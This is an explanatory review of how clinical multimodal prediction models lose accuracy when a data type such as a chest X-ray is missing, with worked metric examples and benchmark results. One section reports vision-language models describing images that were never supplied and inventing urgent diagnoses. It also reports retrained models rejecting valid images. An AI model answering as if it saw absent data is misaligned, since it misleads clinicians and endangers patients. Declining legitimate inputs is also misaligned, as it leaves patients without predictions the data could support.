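# Missing modalities in clinical multimodal AI and their effect on under-resourced patients

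## Clinical models that combine several kinds of patient data

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses data the hospital already holds to estimate something about a patient, such as their risk of dying in hospital or whether they have a disease. Many of these models use a single kind of data, but a growing number combine several, on the reasoning that a chest X-ray, a blood test and a doctor's note each contain information that the others lack. Models that combine data run into problems when a patient is missing one of these kinds.

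In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 70-year-old man with a fever and fast breathing is admitted to intensive care at a small hospital. His health record contains his pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level, blood counts and a doctor's note, but he has no chest X-ray because the hospital's only portable machine is broken. The hospital uses a program that warns of respiratory failure, which its developers trained only on patients who had both a health record and an X-ray. They had good reason to combine the two, since in *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), models with both inputs predicted respiratory failure better than a model with either one alone. Without this man's X-ray, however, the program may return no prediction, or one computed partly from a blank input.

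### What goes in and what comes out

A modality is one kind of patient data. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones: medical images, clinical text, structured records (laboratory results, vital signs, age and sex), physiological signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), molecular data such as gene activity, and readings from wearable devices. The boundaries between modalities are partly a convention. Some researchers count the whole structured record as one modality, while others separate laboratory results from vital signs.

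A multimodal model makes one prediction, usually a risk between 0 and 1, from two or more modalities. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of such models in intensive care. The most common prediction target was death (44 studies), followed by length of stay, diagnosis, and sorting patients by the conditions they have. Structured data appeared in 80 of the studies, text in 54 and images in 28. Of the 73 studies that compared a multimodal model with single-modality ones, 69 found the multimodal model better. The average gain was a modest 4.4% relative improvement in the area under the curve, a standard score of how well a model ranks patients.

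Fusion is the step at which the model combines its modalities, and designs differ in where they put it.

In early fusion, the developer turns each modality into numbers, joins them into one row per patient, and then trains a single model on the rows. In *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction* (Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues, 2025), a full row for a lung-cancer patient held 228 numbers, with 30 from the clinical record, 30 from scans, 134 from microscope slides and 34 from gene activity. A patient without a scan has 30 empty cells. The developer must then either estimate the missing values or leave the patient out, as *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* points out.

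Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own neural network, which condenses the X-ray or the record into a short list of numbers, and a further network combines those lists. All the networks train together, so each is adjusted to reduce errors in the final prediction. This design lets the model use one modality to interpret another. *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shadow on a chest X-ray, which suggests bacterial pneumonia if the patient has fever, a high white-cell count and low oxygen, but is more likely to be a partly collapsed lung or an old change if there are no signs of inflammation. Intermediate fusion was the most common design in the review by Yang and colleagues, used in 54 of the 86 studies.

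In late fusion, a separate model makes a prediction from each modality, and a simple rule, often an average, merges the results. If the model for the clinical record gives a risk of 0.6 and the model for gene activity gives 0.4, the merged risk is 0.5. If there is no gene-activity data, the rule can use 0.6 alone, so late fusion handles missing modalities fairly easily. However, it cannot learn the kind of dependence described in the pneumonia example, because it combines the modalities only after each model has made its prediction.

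A complete-input model is a model that its developers trained on patients with every modality and did not design to handle a missing modality. The term refers to how the model was developed, so it can apply to both early-fusion and intermediate-fusion models.

### Absent, incomplete and poor-quality data

A missing modality is one that is absent entirely for a patient. Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data*, distinguish this from missing values, which are gaps within a modality the patient does have. If the laboratory reports a blood count but no lactate, the lactate is a missing value. Developers have routine ways to handle missing values. Yin and colleagues, for example, carried the last reading forward or used the variable's median, and added a column marking whether each measurement was real. Carrying forward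 works fairly well because a temperature at three o'clock is usually close to the temperature at two. An X-ray that nobody took has no earlier reading to carry forward, so anything put in its place must come from other modalities or other patients. Researchers have paid much less attention to missing modalities. Of the 86 studies in the review by Yang and colleagues, 36 described how they filled missing values in structured data, and 6 dealt explicitly with missing modalities.

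Two other problems resemble a missing modality. The first is a gap within a signal, as when an electrode comes loose and an ECG trace goes flat for four minutes. Most of the recording is still usable. The second is a poor-quality input, such as an X-ray blurred because the patient moved. Every number is present but some are misleading, so a program that checks only for absent data will accept the image. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) tests models under absence and corruption as separate conditions, which is sensible because a model could withstand one and fail under the other.

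A modality is also missing if it is absent at the moment of prediction, even if it becomes available later. Yin and colleagues counted a chest X-ray only if staff took it between 24 hours before admission to intensive care and 48 hours after. A patient whose first X-ray was on the fourth day counts as having none.

Patient data can be missing for many reasons. Farhadizadeh and colleagues mention high cost, safety concerns, broken sensors, corrupted files and patients who drop out. *The Multimodal Paradox* (2025) lists patients' financial limits, incomplete records and restricted access to specialised tests. *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer* (Ruffini, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a scan that exists but is stored in another hospital's archive. Only some of these reasons are related to how ill the patient is, a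 distinction that statisticians study under the name "missingness mechanism".

A patient's availability pattern is the set of modalities that the patient has. If there are four modalities and every patient has the clinical record, there are eight possible patterns, because each of the other three modalities can be present or missing. A complete-input model works only for patients who have all four.

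### How training sets come to be complete

Hospital archives are full of gaps, yet many of the datasets on which researchers train multimodal models have none. The usual explanation is complete-case selection: the researchers keep the patients who have every modality and drop the rest. It is convenient, because many model designs need a number in every position, and it makes comparisons cleaner, because every model then works on the same patients. It can also remove most of the people. Yin and colleagues started from 26,947 intensive-care stays with usable health records at a Boston hospital. When they required a chest X-ray in the time window, 7,149 were left, a little over a quarter. (They tested models on both groups, which makes their work useful for measuring what absence does.)

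In the lung-cancer study, Captier and colleagues collected data on 317 patients at the Institut Curie in France who received pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, as part of their first treatment for metastatic disease. All 317 had a clinical record, 236 had digitised biopsy slides, 201 had a PET/CT scan and 134 had enough leftover biopsy tissue for RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity. Only 80 had all four, because the gaps in different modalities did not all affect the same patients. If the gaps had been independent of one another, about 63 patients would have had all four.

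Each model trained on every patient who had at least one of the modalities it used, including those among the other 237, but was scored only on the 80 so that every combination of modalities had the same test. This is a milder form of complete-case selection than dropping patients from training, but the published scores still describe only the 80. Those patients were somewhat younger than the others and in better condition. Clinicians grade how far illness limits a patient's daily life on a scale called performance status, and only one of the 80 had a grade that meant being unable to work, or worse, against 35 of the other 237. The disease took a median of 386 days to progress in the 80 and 296 days in the whole cohort, although overall survival did not differ significantly. These differences could have arisen without poverty playing any part, because the availability of the scarcest modality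 depended on how much tissue was left over from the biopsy, as well as on the extra cost of sequencing.

When developers apply the same filter to the training data, the model learns only from patients like the 80. They then test it on similar patients, and *The Application of Multimodal Data Fusion Algorithm MULTINet in Postoperative Risk Assessment* warns that the resulting scores overstate how well models will do in routine care.

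### The scores

Four scores are common in this field, and the same model can do well on one and poorly on another. Suppose a model predicts that ten patients have risks of death of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, and 0.1 for each of the other six. The patients at 0.9 and 0.5 die, and the other eight survive.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case, here a patient who died, has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-case. The model orders 15 of the 2 × 8 = 16 case/non-case pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. It fails only on the pair in which the patient who died scored 0.5 and the survivor scored 0.6. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

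AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) depends on how many false alarms come with the true cases. To calculate it for deaths, we rank patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, find the share of patients so far who died at each death, and average those shares. If the first and third patients died, the shares are 1 of 1 and 2 of 3, and the average is 0.83. AUPRC is the more informative score when cases are rare, so *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) uses it as the main measure. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of roughly the share of cases in the data. In one of the datasets in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, 2.73% of the observations are followed by death within 48 hours, so chance gives an AUPRC of about 0.03, and a score of 0.30 is about eleven times the chance level.

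Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, and it depends on the risk threshold. If the hospital acts on any risk of 0.5 or more, the model flags both patients who died and one who survived, so its sensitivity is 100%.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of death of 0.3, about 30 should die. The ten risks in the example add up to 3.0 expected deaths, but only 2 occurred, so the model overestimates risk. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting patients into bins by predicted risk, taking the difference between the predicted and observed rates in each bin, and averaging the differences, weighted by bin size (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026, in *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*).

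The middle column of the table repeats the example with ten times as many survivors and the same spread of risks. The last column shows the original ten patients with all their risks cut in half.

| | Ten patients | Ten times the survivors | Ten patients, risks halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
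| Expected deaths (2 occurred) | 3.0 | 17.4 | 1.5 |

AUROC is the same in every case. Adding survivors lowers AUPRC because more false alarms rank above the second death. Halving the predicted risks doesn't change the order of the patients, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same, but the model no longer flags anyone. Replacing a missing X-ray with a blank could lower a model's predicted risks in the same way, and a study that reported only AUROC would miss it.

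The four scores also don't show when a model returns nothing for some patients. They have to be reported with coverage, the share of patients for whom the model gives any prediction. If a model can score only one patient in four, an AUROC of 0.94 describes its performance on that quarter alone.

### The argument in four premises

The concern about missing modalities and unequal care rests on four premises. It applies to under-resourced patients, meaning those whose clinic, income, insurance or location limits the tests and records they have.

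1. A complete-input model loses accuracy, or gives no prediction, when a modality is absent.
2. Modalities are absent more often among under-resourced patients than among others.
3. The resulting losses fall more heavily on under-resourced patients, who already get less care.
4. Remedies exist that could prevent this.

Each of the four premises needs its own evidence. An engineer can test the first, that models lose accuracy when a modality is missing, by deleting X-rays from a dataset, without knowing who the patients are. The second, that under-resourced patients are more likely to miss tests, depends on equipment, money and distance, not on multimodal models. The third, that missing tests make predictions worse for these patients, requires the first two to be true and the missing test to be one that would have improved their predictions. The fourth is that a remedy could reduce this harm.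 A remedy may recover accuracy when a researcher deletes X-rays at random from a large teaching hospital's data and still do little for a patient whose hospital had no working X-ray machine.

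## Why a model trained on complete data fails when a modality is absent

Under the first premise, the man with no chest X-ray gets either a less accurate prediction or none, depending on how the programmer handled the missing file.

### What the software does with an empty slot

A trained neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and it needs a number in every input position. If a patient's X-ray is missing, the program can stop and report an error. The patient then gets no prediction, but the doctor knows that there is none. Alternatively, the program can fill the X-ray's positions with a placeholder, typically zeros, an average from the training data or a blank image, and calculate a risk as usual. Yin and colleagues, for instance, used zeros for every model in their comparison that had no method of its own for absent X-rays. When a program does this, the doctor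 sees a number between 0 and 1 that looks like any other, with no warning that part of the input was made up.

Setting a missing modality's score to 0 often isn't neutral. Suppose a model's last step adds a constant of −3, a score from the health record and a score from the X-ray. It then converts the total to a risk with the logistic function, which turns a total of 0 into a risk of 0.5 and negative totals into lower risks. The X-ray score averaged 1.5 in the training data, and the constant partly offsets that. A patient with a record score of 1 and an average X-ray would have a total of −0.5 and a risk of 0.38. If the X-ray is missing and the model sets its score to 0, the total falls to −2 and the risk to 0.12, as it would with an unusually healthy X-ray.

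Filling the slot with the average of 1.5 removes that error but leaves another. In training, patients with a fever and low oxygen mostly had abnormal X-rays, so their records were rarely paired with an average X-ray. An intermediate-fusion network, which learns to interpret one modality in light of another, had little or no training data to determine its output for that combination. It still produces a number, because nothing in the calculation checks whether the inputs make sense together. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave an ordinary chest X-ray classifier the same photograph of a cat in place of every X-ray. The classifier reported the finding in question as present 84.0% of the time.

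Many newer models fuse modalities with attention, where the placeholder causes a different problem. The model cuts its inputs into tokens, such as a laboratory value, a word or a whole scan. An attention layer gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the tokens. The conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A token made of zeros typically scores 0, and e⁰ is 1, so it still gets some weight. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) makes the general point that a score of zero does not make a token inert in softmax attention.

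The placeholder's weight depends on the scores of the real tokens. If the placeholder scores 0 and two real tokens score 2 and 1, the placeholder gets 9% of the weight. If the real tokens score −1 and −2, it gets 67%, and their contribution shrinks to a third of what it would be without the placeholder.

The usual fix is a mask, which adds minus infinity to an absent token's score before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, the token gets no weight. *DeliMF* (2026), a model that predicts delirium in intensive care from structured data and clinical text, handles absent text this way. But if every token a layer attends to is absent, the softmax divides zero by zero, so the design needs a route around that layer. A mask added only at prediction time also gives later layers averages unlike those in training. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing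 and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the mask during training as well, so that its cancer models learn from patients with incomplete data.

### Information loss and mismatch loss

Even a perfectly designed program would predict less well for the man without his X-ray, because the X-ray would contain information that his record lacks. Information loss is this unavoidable drop in accuracy. Mismatch loss is the further drop that occurs because developers fitted the program to inputs it no longer has. Better training or design can reduce mismatch loss, but recovering the missing information requires doing the test.

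Suppose the outcome is the sum of two measurements, x₁ from the health record and x₂ from the X-ray. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model trained on both learns to predict x₁ + x₂ and makes no errors.

When the X-ray is absent, the program sets x₂ to 0, which is also its average. The prediction is then x₁ alone, so each patient's error is x₂. The mean squared error is the variance of x₂, which is 1.

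A developer could instead refit the model using x₁ alone. Because the two measurements are correlated, the best linear estimate of x₂ is 0.8x₁, so the refitted model predicts 1.8x₁. Its error, x₂ − 0.8x₁, has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

No linear function of x₁ can have an error below 0.36, and if the measurements follow a normal distribution, no other model using only x₁ can either. So 0.36 of the total error of 1 is information loss, and the remaining 0.64 is mismatch loss.

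For a patient with x₁ = 2, the refitted model predicts 3.6, the average outcome for such patients, while the zero-filled model predicts 2. On average, the zero-filled model underestimates outcomes for patients with above-average x₁ and overestimates them for patients with below-average x₁. If a high outcome means severe illness, its predictions are falsely reassuring for the sickest patients.

If the two measurements have a correlation of r, the information loss is 1 − r² and the mismatch loss is r². When they are uncorrelated, the whole loss is information loss and refitting does not help. At a correlation of 0.95, information loss is only 0.10 and mismatch loss is 0.90. The total is 1 in both cases, so a complete-input model can lose just as much when the missing test mostly duplicates the others as when no other test can replace it.

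### Measuring the two losses

Researchers need three scores to estimate the two losses on real data. The first comes from a model trained and tested on all modalities, the second from a model trained and tested on only the remaining modality, and the third from a model trained on all modalities but tested on only the remaining one. The drop from the first score to the second estimates information loss, and the drop from the second to the third estimates mismatch loss.

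In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on models that combine text and images, with the image as the missing modality. They tried nine model designs on three datasets, 27 settings in all. IU-XRay contains chest X-rays with text, and the other two datasets cover detecting hateful memes and judging whether a picture supports a sentence (SNLI-VE). They reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are real, on a scale of 0 to 100.

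Models trained on both images and text scored 4.74 points lower on average when tested without the image, with drops ranging from 0.08 to 20.29 points. Without the image, they also scored lower than a model trained on text alone in all 27 settings. Some of these differences are negligible (68.96 against 68.99 in one case, less than the variation between training runs), but others are large. The table shows four of the settings, with both differences calculated from the scores.

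| Setting | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, tested on text | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, features joined in one row | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
| Chest X-rays, cross-attention | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 | 3.60 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, averaged encoder outputs | 78.00 | 77.97 | 74.30 | 0.03 | 3.67 |
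| Pictures and sentences, cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |

Over all 27 settings, information loss averages 1.4 points and mismatch loss 3.3, so mismatch accounts for about 70% of the total drop. On the nine chest X-ray settings the two are nearly equal, at 1.6 and 1.5. These drops are small, and the chest X-ray test is easy because the text in IU-XRay comes from radiology reports. Radiologists write these mostly after looking at the image, so a patient who never had an X-ray would have no such report.

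Sui and colleagues trace the mismatch loss to cross-modal dependence, meaning that the way the network processes text comes to depend on the image being present. They measured this by comparing a model trained on both inputs with a model trained on text alone. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, and some combinations of input values, called the layer's principal directions, affect the output much more than others. Sui and colleagues calculated the average angle between the principal directions of corresponding layers in the two models. An angle of 0° means that the two layers respond to the same features of their input. Across the 27 settings, the angle in the layers where text and image interact had a correlation of 0.91 with the drop in score. In the setting with the largest drop, the angle was about 16° in a cross-attention layer and about 2° at the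 final classifier, so the change arose mostly where text and image interact.

The researchers also tested whether this correlation is causal by rotating the principal directions of one interaction layer in the trained model towards those of the text-only model, without training the multimodal model further. In the cross-attention design, the score without an image rose from 66.35 to 74.41 on the picture-and-sentence task, recovering about half of the mismatch loss, and from 80.00 to 81.41 on chest X-rays. Performance with both inputs hardly changed. The same edit gained only 0.01 points on the picture-and-sentence task in BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model, perhaps because the dependence there is spread over many layers. Cross-modal dependence therefore seems to be a cause of mismatch loss in some designs, but one layer doesn't account for all of it.

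### How one modality comes to dominate

Mismatch loss can also arise because part of the model did not learn its task. *MSCR* (2026) defines modality dominance as a fusion network's excessive reliance on easily accessible cues from one modality, at the expense of the others. This reliance results from joint training.

Training adjusts each encoder (the part of the network that processes one modality) by an amount that depends on the error in the joint prediction. Suppose a patient died and the model gives a risk of 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Once the record encoder has learned enough to raise the risk to 0.95, the error is 0.05. The X-ray encoder then receives a correction from this patient about a tenth as strong, even if it has learned nothing. The encoder for the easier modality therefore reduces the error first, and the other encoder stays underdeveloped. Yin and colleagues suggest that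 this happened to X-ray features in their intensive-care data, where most patients had no X-ray.

The clearest measurements come from heart sounds. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (Khan, Islam and Iqbal, 2026) rebuilt AudioFuse, a published model that classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One branch of the model processes the recording's waveform. The other processes a spectrogram of the same recording, an image of the frequencies present at each moment, and holds 72% of the model's parameters.

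On held-out recordings, the fused model had an AUROC of 0.94. Replacing the spectrogram with zeros changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. Replacing the waveform with zeros lowered it to 0.49, which is no better than chance, even though the same spectrogram branch reached 0.93 when trained alone. In the terms of the earlier example, about 0.01 of the 0.45 drop comes from lost information and about 0.44 from mismatch.

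Khan and colleagues tested whether the zeros caused the failure, since the model had never received an all-zero spectrogram in training. They also removed a view by replacing its features with their training average or with features from other recordings, and the spectrogram branch still scored near chance.

In the first two passes of joint training through the data, the waveform branch's weights changed 8.3 times as much, relative to their size, as the spectrogram branch's. The spectrogram branch's AUROC on its own view peaked at 0.64 on average across ten runs and never passed 0.70. Training each branch separately before joint training brought that AUROC back to about 0.90. However, this gave no demonstrated improvement in the fused score over averaging the predictions of two separate models, so a developer who checks only the fused score has little reason to look for the problem or fix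 it.

To test what makes one branch dominate, the researchers planted an artificial clue to the right answer in one view and then in the other. On a set of breathing sounds, the model came to rely on whichever view held the clue. On the heart sounds, the spectrogram branch took over only when its clue predicted the answer better than the real recordings did. The branch with the stronger signal therefore dominates, at least for this pair of branches.

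The evidence is limited, since the full pattern appeared on one of three datasets. On a second collection of heart recordings, the gap was smaller (0.72 alone against 0.56 inside the fused model). No clinic would have the spectrogram without the waveform, because a computer derives both from the same recording. If the same mechanism applies to separate tests, the harm depends heavily on which test a clinic lacks. A hospital without the weaker modality might notice no difference, while one with only the weaker modality would get predictions close to guesswork, even if that modality could support a good model.

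### Models that answer without the image

A vision-language model is a large neural network that takes images and text as input and generates a text reply. Unlike a fixed classifier's output, this reply can indicate that an image is missing, and several research groups have tested whether it does.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images in 20 categories, some medical and some not, without supplying any image. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A reply counted as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind evaluators often use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.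 The same thing could happen in a hospital if an upload fails or another program drops the file, and the reply would look like a reading of a real scan.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of absent image, including an ECG, a chest X-ray and a photograph of skin. "Normal" was among the common answers, but invented diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it. Some of these, such as heart attack and melanoma, would need urgent action.

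Models can make the opposite error on yes-or-no questions. Lotfinia and colleagues asked eight openly available systems 2,548 questions about chest X-rays. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, and in about 60% of those it was. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 30.5% of the 1,852 questions, and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, to 8.1%. These two models would miss most of the disease they were asked about. A third model, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer all of these questions without an image, so the failure is not inevitable.

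Test scores are a poor guide to how a model handles a missing image, because it can get many answers right from the text. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from a set of diagnostic questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 67.6%. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, since the questions describe the patient's symptoms. The researchers therefore also tested 175 questions that clinicians agreed were unanswerable without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of these right, yet GPT-5 got 37.7% and three other models scored between 34% and 38%. The models may have used familiar patterns in the answer options or memorised questions from the internet. The older GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, which was more appropriate but gave it the lowest score, 3.4%.

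These answers have a mathematical cause similar to that of mismatch loss in fusion models. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. They prove that the difference in training error between the two equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. This is the information loss from the earlier example, in different units. When the text of a question makes the answer easy to predict, the difference is small, and training does little to make the model use the image.

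Ahmed and colleagues' second result is that if every training question comes with the right image, the training error doesn't depend on what the model does without one. They suggest that when the image is missing, the model answers as if the most likely image for that question were present. This would also explain why the answers lean towards disease, because people tend to collect medical images, and ask about them, when there is something to see.

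They tested this explanation by adding the missing cases to the training data. Each question appeared once with its correct image and three more times with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The correct reply to these three was to decline. They trained ten models this way, some of them several times, and tested them on 1,000 new questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology and office documents. The models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of the invalid inputs before the training and to 3% to 18% afterwards. Blank images no longer caused any unsupported answers, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

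The retrained models also declined to answer some questions whose images were valid. Across four training runs, the same model rejected between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images, and each rejection leaves a patient without a prediction that the data could have supported.

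## How much accuracy is lost

Information loss and mismatch loss can each be trivial or severe, so testing the first premise requires measurements on real patients. Published figures vary widely, partly because researchers test the effect of missing modalities in three ways that measure different things.

### Three test designs

A removal test is the most direct way to check how a model handles a missing modality. Researchers train the model on patients who have every modality, then delete one at prediction time. The drop in score includes both information loss, because the modality is gone, and mismatch loss, because the model was trained with it. A patient who lacks a modality would face both losses at a hospital that uses such a model. However, the test patients did have the deleted modality, and they may differ from patients who never got it.

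In a matched-gap test, researchers randomly delete modalities from both the training and test data at a chosen rate. The model can then learn to make predictions without an X-ray, which removes much of the mismatch loss. The remaining loss comes mainly from the missing information, and also from having fewer X-rays to learn from. A matched-gap test therefore tends to understate the loss for a model trained on complete inputs.

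A natural-gap test leaves the records as the hospital kept them. It has the most realistic mix of patients, but those with missing X-rays have no complete records for comparison, so researchers compare the fusion model with a model that never uses X-rays.

The test design can greatly change the measured loss of accuracy. In the earlier example of two measurements with a correlation of 0.8, a removal test would give a mean squared error of 1 for patients without an X-ray, while a matched-gap test would give 0.36 if the model learned a separate rule for those patients.

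Some studies do not keep the designs separate. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) criticises the published instructions for one method, IMDer, which tell users to train on all modalities first and then continue training on the same dataset with some modalities missing. By then the model has already learned from the X-rays that the test treats as missing.

### Deleting a modality at prediction

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) tests the effect of removing inputs from a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One neural network makes a prediction from vital signs and another from clinical notes, and a logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the two into a risk. The test set held 2,448 stays, and about 11% of the patients died, so random guessing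 would give an AUPRC of about 0.11.

With both notes and vital signs, the model's AUPRC was 0.565. When one was missing, the system used the other network's prediction after a calibration step. AUPRC fell to 0.456 without notes and to 0.473 without vital signs. AUROC fell much less, from 0.891 to 0.854 without notes and to 0.873 without vital signs.

The two networks in this late-fusion design were trained separately, so neither could come to depend on the other. Even so, each network's scores before calibration show that information loss does not explain the whole drop.

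| AUPRC | Notes missing | Vital signs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both modalities present | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Remaining network, before calibration | 0.485 | 0.526 |
| Remaining network, after calibration | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| Lost with the modality | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| Lost in calibration | 0.029 | 0.053 |

The calibration method, isotonic regression, converts raw scores to risks using a step function that never decreases. Patients on the same step get the same risk, so the model can no longer rank them. When vital signs were missing, these ties accounted for more than half of the total drop. Calibration reduced the notes network's calibration error from 0.209 to 0.143, but the vital-signs network's error barely changed (0.145 to 0.144). Patients without notes were therefore ranked less accurately, with almost no improvement in calibration.

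These figures are uncertain because the test set contains only about 270 deaths. The 95% interval for AUPRC without notes runs from 0.399 to 0.515. Bakumenko and colleagues also left out 528 stays whose notes were missing or unusable, so the result describes patients whose notes the researchers hid and may not hold for patients who had none.

The loss also depends on which modality is missing. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* compares models on Symile-MIMIC, a dataset of chest X-rays, ECGs and laboratory results. One model used modality dropout, which hides whole modalities at random during training so the model learns to predict without them. Its AUROC was 0.727 without laboratory results, 0.697 without the ECG and 0.649 without the X-ray. With only the X-ray, it scored 0.700, close to the 0.713 of a model trained on X-rays alone.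 That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so this model had little mismatch loss left. Its low score without an X-ray is mostly because the other two tests could contribute little to this prediction.

### The same gaps in training and testing

In *MuteBench*, the largest of these comparisons, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six fusion models on nine datasets with more than 390,000 samples in all. The datasets cover intensive care, ECGs, heart sounds, sleep recordings and wearable sensors. They removed inputs with a probability of 20% or 50% and applied the same deletions to every model. In a separate condition, they kept every input but blanked out stretches of time amounting to 20% or 50% of each signal.

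In most of the datasets, Zheng and colleagues removed individual channels, such as single leads of a twelve-lead ECG. A patient missing half of the leads still has an ECG, and the leads record much of the same information. The intensive-care dataset drawn from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, is closer to the clinical problem. Its 5,100 patient episodes have four kinds of input, including images, ECGs and text, and the researchers removed whole kinds of input. The table shows AUROC on that dataset, with the averages calculated from the six scores.

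| Model | Complete | 20% of inputs removed | 50% of inputs removed | 50% of each signal blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseMoE | 0.811 | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.794 |
| Maestro | 0.805 | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.796 |
| CLIMB | 0.782 | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.752 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.750 |
| MIRA | 0.741 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.744 |
| ShaSpec | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.615 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.694 | 0.747 |

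Removing half of the inputs lowered performance by 0.065 on average, about five times the drop from blanking out half of each signal (0.012). Losing whole inputs lowered performance more than losing stretches of each signal on seven of the benchmark's nine datasets. This is consistent with gaps within a signal being easier to fill than a missing modality.

Across all datasets and conditions, ShaSpec lost the least AUROC on average (0.012) and FuseMoE lost the most (0.049). FuseMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each input to a few of the model's sub-networks. Models of this kind lost the most in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and removal rate, perhaps because a missing modality can change which sub-networks the router picks.

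The size of the loss is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. On the intensive-care data, ShaSpec had the smallest loss at the 50% removal rate (0.041) but scored worst in every column. FuseMoE with half its inputs removed scored 0.736, well above ShaSpec's 0.656 with all inputs present. Some of the small losses are also unreliable. On another intensive-care dataset, ShaSpec's AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when inputs were removed, while its F1 score fell to zero, a sign that training had failed.

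Every model in *MuteBench* had trained on data with the gaps it would face, except in one small transfer test between two ECG collections, where gaps appeared only at test time. The losses are therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what a model trained on complete inputs would lose.

### Gaps as they occur in hospital records

CareBench, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, can test models on naturally occurring gaps because 19,798 of its 26,947 intensive-care stays have no X-ray in the time window. It compares 17 models, of which three use a single modality, six are fusion methods for complete data, and eight are fusion methods that accept missing modalities. Each model had to identify which of 25 conditions a patient has, predict death, and predict length of stay.

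Yin and colleagues evaluated every model on the 7,149 stays with an X-ray and again on the full cohort. Their strongest single-modality model on the full cohort was a Transformer that used only the health record. The table compares its AUPRC with that of the 14 fusion models.

| | Stays with an X-ray (7,149) | All stays (26,947) |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying conditions** | | |
| Records-only Transformer | 0.472 | 0.479 |
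| Best fusion model | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| Fusion models ahead of the Transformer | 10 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| **Predicting death** | | |
| Records-only Transformer | 0.447 | 0.504 |
| Best fusion model | 0.481 | 0.511 |
| Fusion models ahead of the Transformer | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On complete data, fusion usually helped. Its gains were often statistically significant for identifying conditions, but often not for predicting death or length of stay. On the full cohort the advantage shrank, and 11 of the 14 fusion models predicted death less well than the Transformer that did not use X-rays. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so for about half of the 11, "no better" is a fairer description than "worse".

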